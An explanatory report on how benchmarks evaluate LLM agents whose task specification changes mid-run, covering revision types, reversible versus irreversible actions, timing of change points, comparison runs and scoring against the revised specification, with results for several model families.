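# Evaluating LLM agents when the specification changes mid-task: output quality, wasted actions and comparisons across model families

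## Agents, specifications and changes made during a task

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools. Tools are programs that read or change something outside the model, such as a web search, a file editor, an email client or a booking system. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and limits the number of steps. The specification is everything the user currently requires of the result.

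The specification can change while the agent is working. For example, a user asks for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston, looks at the first options, and then rules out overnight flights. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to test how agents handle such changes. Some of these benchmarks measure both how well the final output fits what the user now wants and how the change affected efficiency, including how much earlier work was wasted.

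Incomplete first instructions are common, at least in programming. For *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), annotators read a sample of real sessions with coding agents and judged that in 56% of them, the user's first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. That figure includes requirements that users raised after the agent had finished a turn, so it is a poor measure of how often people interrupt an agent while it is working. Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code measured interruptions more directly. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, though some of these interruptions will not have changed any requirement.

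### The run and the change point

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DynaRev*, a benchmark for agents that operate websites, write a run up to step t as a sequence:

τₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ)

Each s is an observation, such as a page of search results, and each a is the agent's next action, such as a click. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) also includes the user's messages in the sequence. Its runs consist of actions, thoughts, observations and "injections", which are messages from the user that arrive at times the agent cannot predict.

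They also distinguish between the agent's context, meaning the information it has gathered and its reasoning so far, and the state of the outside world. A run changes both. The harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it often can't undo changes to the outside world. For example, erasing the record of a sent email from the context does not unsend the email.

A revision is a user message, sent while the agent is working, that adds, replaces, narrows or withdraws a requirement. The change point is the step of the run at which the agent receives it. From then on, the agent has to meet the revised specification, which includes the original requirements that still hold. A follow-up request differs from a revision because it comes after the agent has delivered a result, which can be scored against the specification it was given. When a revision arrives, the work is unfinished,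 the agent's current plan may no longer make sense, and a tool call may still be in progress.

Developers of agent software have to decide whether to steer or queue a new message. GitHub's *Steering and queueing messages in the Copilot SDK* explains that steering redirects the agent in the middle of a turn, while queueing holds the message until the turn is complete. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, the guide to a similar feature for its GPT-6 models, warns developers that steering leaves earlier actions in place and that a tool already running carries on. A person or some part of the system therefore still has to deal with what the agent did before the message arrived.

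### Kinds of revision

Zhai and colleagues tested five kinds of revision. The first three examples below follow theirs. The last two are illustrations in the same setting, where an agent plans an event.

| Kind | Effect on the specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | A new requirement joins the old ones | Invite the marketing team too |
| Replacement | One requirement takes the place of another | Make it an outdoor barbecue |
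| Narrowing | The range of acceptable results shrinks | Keep the budget under 5,000 |
| Withdrawal | A requirement lapses | Don't send a reminder after all |
| Change of priority | The order of the work changes | Settle the catering before the venue |

Other benchmarks classify revisions differently, and the same term can have different meanings. Zhang and colleagues call "only consider nonstop flights" an additive revision because it keeps the earlier constraints. Under the scheme in the table, it could equally count as narrowing. Scores on "additive" revisions are therefore not directly comparable across benchmarks.

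Zhang and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of replacement. An unconditional override swaps one constraint for another, as when a user who wanted a daytime flight asks for an overnight one. A conditional override depends on something the agent has yet to find out, as when a user will accept an overnight flight if daytime flights cost more than $150 extra. The agent then has to look up the fares to determine which requirement applies.

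Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, use three kinds of change: addition, retraction, and "revision" in the narrow sense of correcting a mistaken request. They built their cases backwards from existing web tasks, so that the first request and the later messages together amount to the original task. Scoring is reliable because the correct answers already exist. They describe their interruptions as informational, meaning that none of them resets the agent or invalidates its progress, so the benchmark is poorly suited to studying wasted work.

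Classifying changes by their consequences fits that purpose better. *GitHarness* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change: completion supplies a missing detail, elicitation opens a new dimension of the task, and shift revises or withdraws an earlier requirement. By these definitions, only a shift invalidates part of what the agent has already produced.

### What the agent can take back

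The trouble a revision causes depends heavily on what the agent has already done. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing, since the world is unchanged | Reading a file, fetching a web page |
| Exactly undoable | An inverse action that restores the earlier state | Creating a file, setting a flag |
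| Compensable | A further action that leaves things acceptable, though not as they were | Sending an email, booking a ticket |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

Their name for the read-only class, "Idempotent", is slightly misleading. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of setting a flag. An action belongs to this class only if it changes nothing. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate ordinary software through its windows and buttons, includes the other three classes and gives examples from that setting: toggling a checkbox on a form not yet submitted, sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification, and deleting an account's archives.

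An earlier action may conflict with the revised specification. If the action only read something, there is nothing to undo. If it has an exact inverse, the agent can run the inverse, usually with little overhead. If it is compensable, it adds overhead that no method can avoid. If it is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the revised specification. Zhai and colleagues call this the Irreversibility Cost Principle and conclude that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility".

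The principle follows from the definitions and applies only once the agent has acted. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner or a more capable model cannot reduce these costs and that only different tools or workflows can, such as a booking system that allows cancellations. But one workflow change they recommend is delaying irreversible steps, which a more careful agent could do unprompted. For example, an agent that shows the user a draft before sending it has no sent message to correct if the user objects.

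### Compensation and the saga pattern

The third class has a long history in database research. A database transaction is a group of operations that the system must carry out completely or not at all, and the usual way to guarantee this is to lock the data involved until the transaction ends. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, were concerned with transactions that last for hours or days and keep everyone else waiting. They proposed breaking such a transaction into a series of smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, which other users' transactions can run between. Each small transaction except the last has a compensating transaction, C₁ for T₁ and so on. They called the whole series a saga. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will take place:

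T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Either the saga runs to its end, or the system compensates for the completed part in reverse order.

Compensation undoes a transaction's effect, but it doesn't have to restore the earlier state and often shouldn't. If T₁ reserves a seat on a flight, C₁ can cancel the booking by subtracting one from the number of reservations. Restoring the old number could erase bookings that other customers made in the meantime. Garcia-Molina and Salem extend the idea to actions outside the database. One can compensate for a letter by sending a second letter that explains the problem, and for a cheque by telling the bank to stop payment. They note that there may be no way to undo a transaction that fires a missile.

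Even successful compensation leaves some effects of the original action in place. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop can refund the price, but the sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and the shop needs a policy on each. Similarly, some recipients of an email will have acted on it before they read a correction.

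Sagas can also be partly undone. If the system saved its state after T₁ and then crashed after T₂, it can run C₂ and resume from the saved point, keeping the result of T₁. This is the more interesting case for an agent, but the analogy is limited. A saga can run T₂ again as written because its goal stays the same after a failure. When the specification is revised, the agent's goal changes, so the agent must work out which earlier actions conflict with the new requirement and plan different ones.

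### An example: from indoor dinner to outdoor barbecue

In one case that Zhai and colleagues ran, an agent planning an event completes eight steps that are read-only or can be undone exactly. At step 9 it emails a proposal for an indoor dinner, and the user then asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. The table fills in the details of the first eight steps for illustration.

| Steps | Action | Class | After the revision |
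|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Search for indoor venues | Read-only | No longer useful |
| 3–5 | Search for the guests' free dates, their diets and local caterers | Read-only | Still useful |
| 6 | Draft a plan that describes an indoor dinner | Exactly undoable | Needs rewriting |
| 7–8 | Draft an overall budget and a guest list | Exactly undoable | Still valid |
| 9 | Email a proposal for an indoor dinner | Compensable | Wrong, and already sent |

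The full scenario has six more steps: booking the venue, ordering the catering, sending invitations, sending a reminder, paying a deposit and making the final payment. The handling method, which is the rule the system follows when responding to a revision, determines what happens to these steps.

The crudest rule is to ignore the message. The agent books an indoor venue, orders the dinner, invites the guests and pays. It still uses all nine earlier steps, but the user gets the wrong event and nobody can reverse the payments.

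Under the rule of continuing, the harness adds the barbecue to the specification and the agent carries on from step 10, with no procedure for reviewing what it has done. It may well book an outdoor site and order the right food, but the emailed proposal still describes an indoor dinner. An agent might notice this and send a correction unprompted. If it doesn't, the recipients will expect an indoor dinner while the agent arranges a barbecue.

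Repairing means finding the earlier work that conflicts with the revision, fixing it and keeping the rest. Here the agent sends a correction, rewrites the plan and searches for outdoor sites. It keeps the dates, the diets, the caterers, the budget and the guest list.

To restart, the agent first reverses or compensates for what it has done, here by deleting the three drafts and sending a correction. It then begins again from an empty context with the revised specification. The indoor dinner is no longer in the context to mislead it, but it has to repeat searches whose results were still good. Yang and colleagues warn that regenerating everything may also alter parts that were already right. Restarting also uses up steps, and in the run of this case that Zhai and colleagues describe, the agent reached its step limit before it finished.

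Developers who use LangChain's commercial platform for hosting agents already choose between rules of this sort. *Double texting*, part of the platform's documentation, lists four settings for a message that arrives during a run. "Reject" refuses the new message, which amounts to ignoring it. "Enqueue" treats it as a follow-up, so the event planner would book and pay for the indoor dinner before it read about the barbecue. "Interrupt" keeps the progress so far and continues with the new input. "Rollback" resembles a restart, except that it discards the original request along with the work. If the second message said only "make it an outdoor barbecue", the new run would start without the budget or the guest list. Unlike a repair, none of the four settings selects which earlier work to keep.

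Scoring only the final output would not distinguish a successful restart from a successful repair. Both end with a properly planned barbecue and a correction emailed to the recipients, although the restart threw away nine steps and the repair kept most of them. Counting only discarded steps would be worse, because the agent that ignored the user and the agent that continued would both get the best possible score, zero. Only an inspection of the bookings and emails would show that one had arranged a barbecue and the other a dinner.

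## Delivering the change and choosing the comparison runs

A test needs a rule for placing the change point, because the timing affects how well an agent can handle the change. In the event-planning example, there would have been no email to correct if the user had asked for a barbecue one step earlier, while no handling method could have fully satisfied the user after the final payment. The test also needs comparison runs, because a low score after a revision may only mean that the agent couldn't do the task even without a mid-task change.

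### Rules for placing the change point

StreamBench (Zhai and colleagues) delivers the revision right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action. InterruptBench (Zou and colleagues) normally delivers it at 60% of the length of an earlier run without interruptions. DynaRev (Zhang and colleagues) delivers it when the agent reaches a particular stage of the task. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses nine scheduled positions, each a fixed number of actions into the run. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) delivers a correction when the agent first uses the outdated information.

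| Change point | Equal between agents | Not equal between agents |
|---|---|---|
| After the first action that is hard to undo (StreamBench) | The agent has just done something that conflicts with the revision | Number of earlier actions, amount of useful work |
| At 60% of an earlier run (InterruptBench) | Share of the agent's own earlier run | Number of earlier actions, stage of the task |
| At a stage of the task (DynaRev) | Stage of the task | Number of earlier actions, route taken, side effects |
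| After a scheduled number of actions (SWE-Shift) | Number of earlier actions | Stage of the task, state of the files |
| At first use of the information (AGIBenchmark) | The agent is starting to rely on outdated information | Number of earlier actions, other work done |

These differences matter most when counting wasted actions. Suppose two agents are looking for a flight, and their uninterrupted runs take 10 and 24 actions. Under the 60% rule, the revision reaches the first agent after 6 actions and the second after about 14. If the harness then restarts both agents, it discards all of those actions. The number discarded doesn't depend on how well either agent responds to the revision, because the harness discards the work before the agent can respond.

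Other rules don't remove the problem. If both agents get the revision when they reach the list of flights, restarting may still waste 6 actions for one and 14 for the other, because one took a longer route. If both get it after 6 actions, a restart wastes 6 actions in each run, but one agent has its list of flights and the other may still be filling in the search form. Dividing by the number of earlier actions doesn't help, since a restart wastes 100% of them for every agent. Comparing two ways of handling the revision at the same change point is more informative. If the slower agent could repair its work by discarding only 3 of its 14 actions, the saving of 11 would be due to repairing instead of restarting.

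**After an action that is hard to undo.** StreamBench has three scenarios: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. All three follow the pattern of the event-planning example, with the first compensable action at step 9 and a revision that contradicts it. There is always something to repair, which makes differences between handling methods easier to detect. But real users can change their minds at any point, not just after an agent has sent an email, so StreamBench is a poor guide to how much work a typical revision wastes.

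Zhai and colleagues also varied when the revision arrived in 8,400 simulated runs, using a simple program in place of the language model. When the revision came before any action that was hard to undo, they counted no wasted actions for restarting. The average waste from restarting rose to 5.33 actions when the revision came just after the first such action, 6.67 when it came about 90% of the way through, and 7.67 when it came after the last. For their repair method, the average rose from 0 to 2.10. When a benchmark introduces the change can therefore determine much of the waste it reports.

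Zou and colleagues deliver the change at a chosen percentage of an earlier run. For each task, they first let the agent carry out the initial request to the end and count its actions. They then replay the recorded actions up to that percentage, insert the user's message and let the agent continue. The interrupted and uninterrupted runs therefore have identical actions up to the message.

One weakness is that the length of the earlier run depends on how it ended. The web tasks that InterruptBench adapts allow up to 30 model calls by default. An agent that gets lost and uses all 30 would receive the revision after about 18 calls, however little it had achieved.

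The chosen percentage can also change how models compare. With the message at 20%, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both completed 47.3% of tasks. At 80%, Opus completed 57.0% and Sonnet 42.4%. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are less trustworthy, because their figures are identical at 40%, 60% and 80% on every website, which looks like a copying error.

**After a scheduled number of actions.** Huang and colleagues start from a reference solution and cut it off before the first action whose correctness depends on the change. If N actions remain, the nine change points come after

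kⱼ = ⌈jN/10⌉ actions, for j = 1, …, 9

where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 20, for example, the change comes after 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18 actions. These are the evaluated agent's own actions, which may look nothing like the reference solution, so Huang and colleagues warn that the positions are not equal stages of the task. An agent may even finish before the scheduled point, in which case it gets credit if the checks confirm that its work is complete. The advantage of nine positions is that they can reveal an effect of timing, which a single position would hide.

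### DynaRev's task stages

Zhang and colleagues made their 181 tasks from two existing sets of web tasks with fixed goals. They split each original request into requirements that an evaluator can check separately. The first message contains enough of these to read as a natural request, and later messages add the rest. For tasks with an override, they also added a preference that the user later replaces. Of the tasks, 76 only add requirements, 62 include an unconditional override and 43 include a conditional one. The average task has about seven requirements and 3.2 rounds of instructions, including the first.

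Each revision has a milestone, a stage that any successful attempt at the current goal should reach. In one example, the user asks for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles. The agent reaches the milestone when it has completed the initial search and seen the results, and the user then asks for nonstop flights only.

Zhang and colleagues derive each milestone only from the goal already given. If they also used the coming revision, they might choose a milestone such as "the agent has applied the nonstop filter", which an agent has no reason to reach before it receives the new requirement. They also avoid naming particular clicks or requiring particular results, so a search that finds no flights still counts as completed.

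During a run, a judge model (a language model that assesses another model's work) decides whether the agent has reached the milestone. If so, the harness delivers the revision before the agent's next step. If the agent declares the task finished while revisions are still waiting, the harness intercepts the declaration and delivers the next revision. This helps every agent receive the same messages, but revisions delivered at that point are closer to follow-up requests than to changes made during the work.

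The judge model can also get the timing wrong. Two people checked 30 of its decisions by comparing the web page at the moment of delivery with the one before it. One judged 90.0% of the deliveries correctly timed and the other 76.7%. They agreed on 25 of the 30, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.438 (1 is perfect agreement). The check covered only revisions that the harness had delivered, so it could not reveal milestones that the judge model missed entirely.

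To compare their rule with a fixed percentage, Zhang and colleagues measured where the first milestone fell in a subset of tasks. They divided the step at which the revision arrived by the length of a run where the same agent received only the first instruction, and capped the result at 100%. The average was 56.8%, close to InterruptBench's 60%, but the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points.

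Agents also reached the milestone at different stages of their runs on the same task. The median gap between the earliest and latest agent was 36.4 percentage points, with each agent's progress measured as a share of its own run length. The gap exceeded 20 points in 70.0% of tasks and 40 points in 46.7%. A message sent 60% of the way through each run could therefore reach one agent well after it had found the search results and another well before.

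Some of this spread is probably unrelated to the milestones. The measure also depends on the length of the second run, so an agent that gives up early in that run will appear to reach its milestone late. Repeated runs by the same agent would show how much of the spread is ordinary variation. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a fixed percentage as the same stage of work for every agent.

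### Forking a run into two copies

Comparing a run that includes a revision with a separate run that doesn't has a basic problem: the runs may differ before the revision arrives. If an agent happens to open the wrong file at step 3 of one run, the result may be worse for that reason alone. Averaging over many runs reduces this problem, but SWE-Shift removes it by making both runs start from the same saved state. For each agent, scenario and position, the procedure is:

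1. The agent works on the original task up to the scheduled change point. This shared part of the run is the prefix.
2. The harness saves the history visible to the agent, the files, the available tools, the settings and the counters.
3. The harness restores this saved state twice.
4. One copy continues without the change. The other receives the change at the fork.
5. Each copy then has up to one million tokens to finish. The evaluator scores the unchanged copy under the original conditions and the changed copy under the new ones.

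The unchanged copy tests whether the agent could have finished the original task from that point. If the agent fails on this copy, it was probably already having problems before the change. If it succeeds there but fails on the changed copy, the change is a more likely explanation. All 17 systems that Huang and colleagues tested succeeded less often on the changed copies.

After the fork, the two copies can still differ by chance, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent would succeed from a saved state 70% of the time and the two copies' outcomes are independent. Even if neither copy received the change, the second would fail in 30% of the pairs in which the first succeeded. Restoring the state a third time, again without the change, would directly measure how often two identical copies disagree.

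Forking also requires control over everything the agent can affect. That is practical for a code repository and simulated services, but not for a live airline website or a real email account. Most of SWE-Shift's changes are not revisions by a user. Only 10 of its 120 scenarios revise the goal, another 10 reveal a constraint the agent did not know about, and 10 more give corrective feedback. The rest change things such as the agent's code, tools or available evidence. The forking method would work equally well for a larger set of user revisions.

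### Runs without the update

In the simplest reference run, the agent never receives the revision. SWE-Shift scores this run against the original specification to test whether the agent could do the original task. Scoring it against the revised specification instead shows how much of the final score the agent could have earned without hearing from the user.

Zou and colleagues use the second kind. When the user's message corrected a mistake in the request, most models scored near zero without the message, so success depended on using the correction. When the message withdrew a constraint, scores without it were notably higher, probably because a result that meets a strict request often meets a looser one too. A 40% success rate after a revision is therefore better evidence of adaptation when the revision corrects a mistake than when it withdraws a constraint.

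They describe these runs as a lower bound, but that holds only on average. In the tests that added a requirement, each model succeeded without the message but failed with it on 1 to 5 of 165 tasks. Some of these cases may be due to chance, and in others the message may have confused the agent.

### Separating revisions from longer conversations

A revision also makes the conversation longer, and models may do worse in long conversations even when nothing changes. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested this explanation with IntentFlux, a benchmark in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. They compared three versions of 125 tasks:

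- With the final requirements in a single message, the mean score was 0.778 out of 1.
- With the final requirements in the first message, followed by neutral messages confirming that nothing had changed, it was 0.734.
- With requirements that changed over the same number of turns, it was 0.469.

The total drop is 0.309. The extra neutral turns account for 0.044 of it, or about 14%, by this report's calculation, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. The remaining 0.265 includes more than the effect of changed requirements, because the agent has the whole specification from the first message in the neutral version but has to assemble it from several messages in the changing version.

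In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate these effects more finely. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks in tool use, programming, databases and mathematics, each in several matched versions. In one example, the user first mentions buying four bags, and the versions then differ in what happens to that requirement. The answer is $300 for four bags and $150 for two. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models.

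| Version | What the user does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | States the whole original task at once | 91.7% |
| Original | Reveals the same task over several messages | 55.4% |
| Neutral | Also clarifies a requirement twice, changing nothing | 51.0% |
| Revised | Instead proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| Retained | Instead proposes the same change and rejects it | 47.4% |

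Spreading the task over several messages causes by far the largest drop, 36.3 points. Two neutral clarifications lower the score by another 4.4 points. An accepted change lowers it by only 1.1 points more than those clarifications do, while a rejected change lowers it by 3.6 points more, even though it leaves the task unchanged. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat something the user merely mentioned as a current requirement.

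They also found that the revised tasks were not harder in themselves, since accuracy was 90.9% when a single message stated the revised task directly. An evaluator who compared this version only with the revised conversation would find a drop of 41 points (this report's calculation) and might attribute all of it to the user's change of mind. The neutral conversation shows that most of the drop would have happened without that change.

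This is a reason to doubt that changed requirements cause all of the remaining drop in IntentFlux. They may still cause much of it, because IntentFlux conversations can contain many more changes than the single one in Intent-Eval. Both evaluations score only what the model produces at the end of the conversation, so they test whether it can work out what the user currently wants, but not whether it can undo work based on an earlier request.

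An interruption can also lower an agent's success rate when the requirements stay the same. *ContinuityBench* stops an agent partway through a task and resumes the task from the state its tools have reached. The resumed agent gets no earlier context, a structured summary, or a summary with the full action history. Average success fell from 41.7% without interruption to 28.0% with it. If a harness clears or summarizes the agent's context when a revision arrives, a comparison run should do the same without changing the task. Otherwise, evaluators may attribute the effects of lost context to the revision.

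### Full-information runs

In a full-information run, the agent gets the revised specification at the start. The difference in results between this run and one where the revision arrives mid-task is the total loss from learning about the change late, including misunderstandings, repeated work and any damage the agent did before the change point. Zhai and colleagues call their full-information run the "Oracle" and use it as an upper bound. They note that no agent could achieve it during a real task, because the agent would have to know the revision before the user sends it.

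Full-information runs do not always score highest. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same 61 programming tasks in three ways. Average success was 40.3% with all requirements upfront, 51.6% when they arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. The final requirements and checks were identical, but agents given everything upfront had one session to complete the work, while staged requests let them return to it several times. The later messages came after the agent had finished a response, so they were follow-up requests rather than interruptions.

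Results are more mixed when both kinds of delivery have the same step limit. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 30 DynaRev tasks that only add requirements, with a limit of 100 steps for both. Across five models, scores were better with staged delivery in 48 of the 150 pairs, worse in 42 and the same in 60.

Zhu and colleagues found a clearer drop in success when corrections arrived mid-task. They ran 15 models on 24 tasks, once with the final information from the start and once with a correction along the way. The correction turned success into failure in 52 of the 360 model-task pairs and failure into success in 20, a net loss of 8.9 percentage points by this report's calculation. Because they ran each pair only once per condition, some changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

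A full-information run can score lower than a revised run because it is only one attempt by an imperfect agent. But the best possible full-information run sets an upper limit on the score, and a revised run may be unable to match it after a harmful action. For example, an event planner that learns about the barbecue after step 9 has already sent the wrong proposal and can only correct it, whereas one that knew from the start would not have sent it.

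To make this precise, let s₀ be the state at the start and s the state at the change point. Let V be the best score that anyone could still reach from a given state under the revised specification. Leaving aside limits on the number of steps, any result reachable from s is also reachable from s₀ by taking the same actions again, so V(s) ≤ V(s₀). If the agent's actual score is Q, its shortfall has two parts:

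V(s₀) − Q = [V(s₀) − V(s)] + [V(s) − Q]

The first bracket is the loss from what the agent did before the revision arrived, which no handling method can recover. The second is the loss from how the agent and harness responded. A comparison with a full-information run measures both together, so it can make a good response look poor. The first bracket is zero if the scoring rule accepts a correction email as full compensation, but it may be large if the agent has made a payment that it can't reverse.

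StreamBench gives some evidence on this point, but its text and printed averages disagree. Zhai and colleagues varied the share of available tools that were read-only or exactly undoable. They report that, on a scale from 1 to 5, their repair method scored 0.19 points below the full-information run when the share was 100% and 0.87 below it when the share was 25%. Subtracting their printed averages, a calculation made for this report, gives gaps of 0.19, 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 for shares of 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%. The calculated gap is smallest when the agent can undo everything, as the argument predicts, but it does not keep growing as more actions become hard to undo.

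Huang and colleagues deal with the problem by choosing only scenarios in which a reference solution can still succeed after the change with the tools available to the agent. An agent that has followed the reference solution up to the change can therefore still succeed fully, but one that has taken its own route may already have done something it can't undo.

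## Scoring the final output against the revised specification

In the event-planning example, a full score should require the outdoor barbecue the user asked for, a budget, date and guest list that fit the original request, and a correction sent to everyone who received the proposal for an indoor dinner. Evaluators have used four main methods to check requirements like these: running an existing task's automatic checks, comparing the environment before and after the run, checking each requirement separately, and asking a judge model for an overall rating.

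### Reusing the checks of an existing task

An evaluator can avoid writing new checks by starting from a task that already has them. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, take a problem with a known answer and build a conversation backwards from it:

1. A language model extracts what the user wants done and the details, such as finding a restaurant in Brooklyn.
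2. It invents earlier values for some details, such as New York, which the user will later replace.
3. It can also invent an earlier task that leads into the final one, such as finding a restaurant before booking a table.
4. A scheduler spreads all this over several messages, so that the last one completes the original problem.

The original check then applies to the agent's final answer, without new annotation or a judge model. InterruptBench, described earlier, uses the same principle.

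Tack and colleagues converted problems in mathematics, database queries, web search and software repair into conversations. In their main test, the user revealed details late, revised details and switched to a new task, each twice per conversation. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% in mathematics and from 86.0% to 80.0% in software repair. Revisions explain little of this drop, since GPT 5.5 scored 97.0% in mathematics and 90.0% in software repair when the user only revised details. When the user only switched tasks, it scored 87.5% and 82.0%. The user switches after fully specifying the previous task, so a switch is closer to a follow-up request than to a revision.

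GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored zero in software repair in the main test, although they scored 56% to 84% on the single-message versions. Tack and colleagues explain that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn. They had raised the limit to 200 for two other models. The zeros are therefore poor evidence that these models misunderstood what the user wanted.

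The check is also exact only for the final turn. An agent could email the wrong people halfway through and still give the right answer at the end.

### Comparing the environment before and after

The evaluator can catch such side effects only by looking at what the agent changed. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) gave agents working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The harness saves all the data in these services before and after each run, then lists every record the agent added, deleted or modified.

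In one task, the user asks the agent to delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the other copy. The evaluator expects one deletion and one update. Any other change counts as a side effect, apart from changes to fields such as timestamps, which the evaluator ignores. The score is:

task score = clean × number of expected changes found

Here "clean" is 1 if the evaluator can account for every change and 0 if not. An agent that makes eight of ten expected changes but also deletes an unrelated record scores 0 out of 10.

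Agent-Diff's tasks have fixed specifications, so this rule would need adjusting for revisions. Even if the event planner repairs its work perfectly, the final state still contains an email proposing an indoor dinner. That email matches nothing in the revised specification, so the rule would give the agent zero. An evaluator could fix this by taking another snapshot at the change point and accepting the old email if a correction follows it. Drafts that the agent created and then deleted don't affect the score, because they appear in neither the first snapshot nor the last.

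### Checking requirements one by one

Many requirements are hard to check by comparing records. If a user wants the cheapest nonstop flight, the evaluator has to know what the airline's website offered. In DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues use a judge model to break each constraint into claims and verify them separately. For example, if every hotel in the answer must offer free breakfast, the judge checks one claim for each hotel. It verifies some claims from the final answer and others from the pages that the agent visited. If it finds no page that supports a claim, it treats the constraint as unmet.

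Let Cᵢ be the set of constraints that the evaluator scores for task i, and let zᵢ,c be 1 if the agent met constraint c and 0 if it didn't. The share of constraints satisfied is:

qᵢ = (1 / |Cᵢ|) Σ zᵢ,c, summed over all c in Cᵢ

Strict success is:

yᵢ = 1 if qᵢ = 1, and 0 otherwise

An agent that meets six of seven constraints therefore gets q = 0.857 and y = 0. Averaging q and y over all 181 tasks gives the first two columns of results below. The other three columns concern the agent's immediate response to a revision.

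| Model | Share of constraints met | Strict success | Suitable immediate responses | Revision met after a suitable response | Revision met after an unsuitable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.735 | 42.5% | 69.4% | 0.720 | 0.696 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.698 | 43.1% | 66.8% | 0.683 | 0.644 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.681 | 36.5% | 68.3% | 0.677 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.604 | 39.2% | 68.4% | 0.609 | 0.577 |
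| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.598 | 28.2% | 68.8% | 0.587 | 0.465 |

The two scores rank the models differently. Claude met a larger share of constraints than Qwen (0.681 against 0.604), but Qwen fully completed more tasks (39.2% against 36.5%). On the tasks that each model didn't fully complete, Claude met about 50% of the constraints and Qwen met about 35% (this report's calculation). Qwen's lead in fully completed tasks is only about 5 tasks out of 181, so it could be due to chance.

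Whether strict success or the share of constraints met matters more depends on the task. A flight that meets every requirement except the date is useless, but a list of ten hotels with one missing price is still helpful. The share depends on how finely the evaluator divides the request, and it weights every constraint equally. Strict success avoids both problems but treats a near miss as a complete failure.

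The share can also be high when the agent misses a revision. If a task has six original constraints and the revision adds a seventh, an agent that ignores the revision can still score 0.857. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate the share separately for the constraints that each message introduced or modified. GPT-6.1 Sol met 63.1% of the constraints in the first message, 60.6% of those in the first revision and 28.5% of those in the fourth and later revisions. Part of this decline is probably because tasks with many revisions tend to be harder. Also, the constraints in a revision count as unmet even if the agent reached its step limit before the revision arrived.

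### Immediate response and final result

An agent may react sensibly to a revision and still fail to satisfy it. To measure the reaction separately, Zhang and colleagues showed the judge up to three actions after each revision and asked whether those actions fitted the user's new intent. The five models responded suitably to between 66.8% and 69.4% of revisions, averaged by task. These rates barely predicted the models' final results. DeepSeek had the lowest rate of suitable responses and the highest strict success, while GPT had the second-highest rate and the lowest strict success.

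Each model's results were somewhat better after a suitable response, with the gap ranging from 0.024 for Gemini to 0.122 for GPT. Even then, the models left between 28% and 41% of the revision's constraints unmet on average. In one failed run, the agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable but then chose a more expensive one.

Three actions may be too few to judge whether a model has responded suitably. After responses judged unsuitable, four of the five models still went on to meet more than half of the revision's constraints. Some may have been finishing a useful step first, such as filling in the rest of a search form. The measure helps diagnose where a run went wrong, but it can't replace checking the result.

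### Detecting obedience to withdrawn instructions

A withdrawn instruction is useful in a test only if following it changes the score. Suppose a user asks for a program that lists customers, tells the agent to leave out anyone without a phone number, and then withdraws that instruction. If every customer in the test data has a phone number, a program that still obeys the instruction will pass.

IntentFlux tests agents with a simulated user who changes requirements. Some of the user's instructions are decoys, which the user later withdraws. Zhang and colleagues keep a decoy only if obeying it changes the original task's grade. The user also gives variants, plausible values that are later replaced. In the hardest version, a conversation has up to five variants for each goal and up to five decoys.

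All eight models tested did much worse in these conversations. They earned full credit on 57.6% to 64.0% of the 125 tasks when given the final task directly, but on 18.4% to 26.4% in the hardest version. The first range understates how well they did, because the 42 data-description and summary tasks use continuous scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash earned full credit on none of those 42, so its 63.2% amounts to 79 of the other 83 tasks, or 95%, by this report's calculation.

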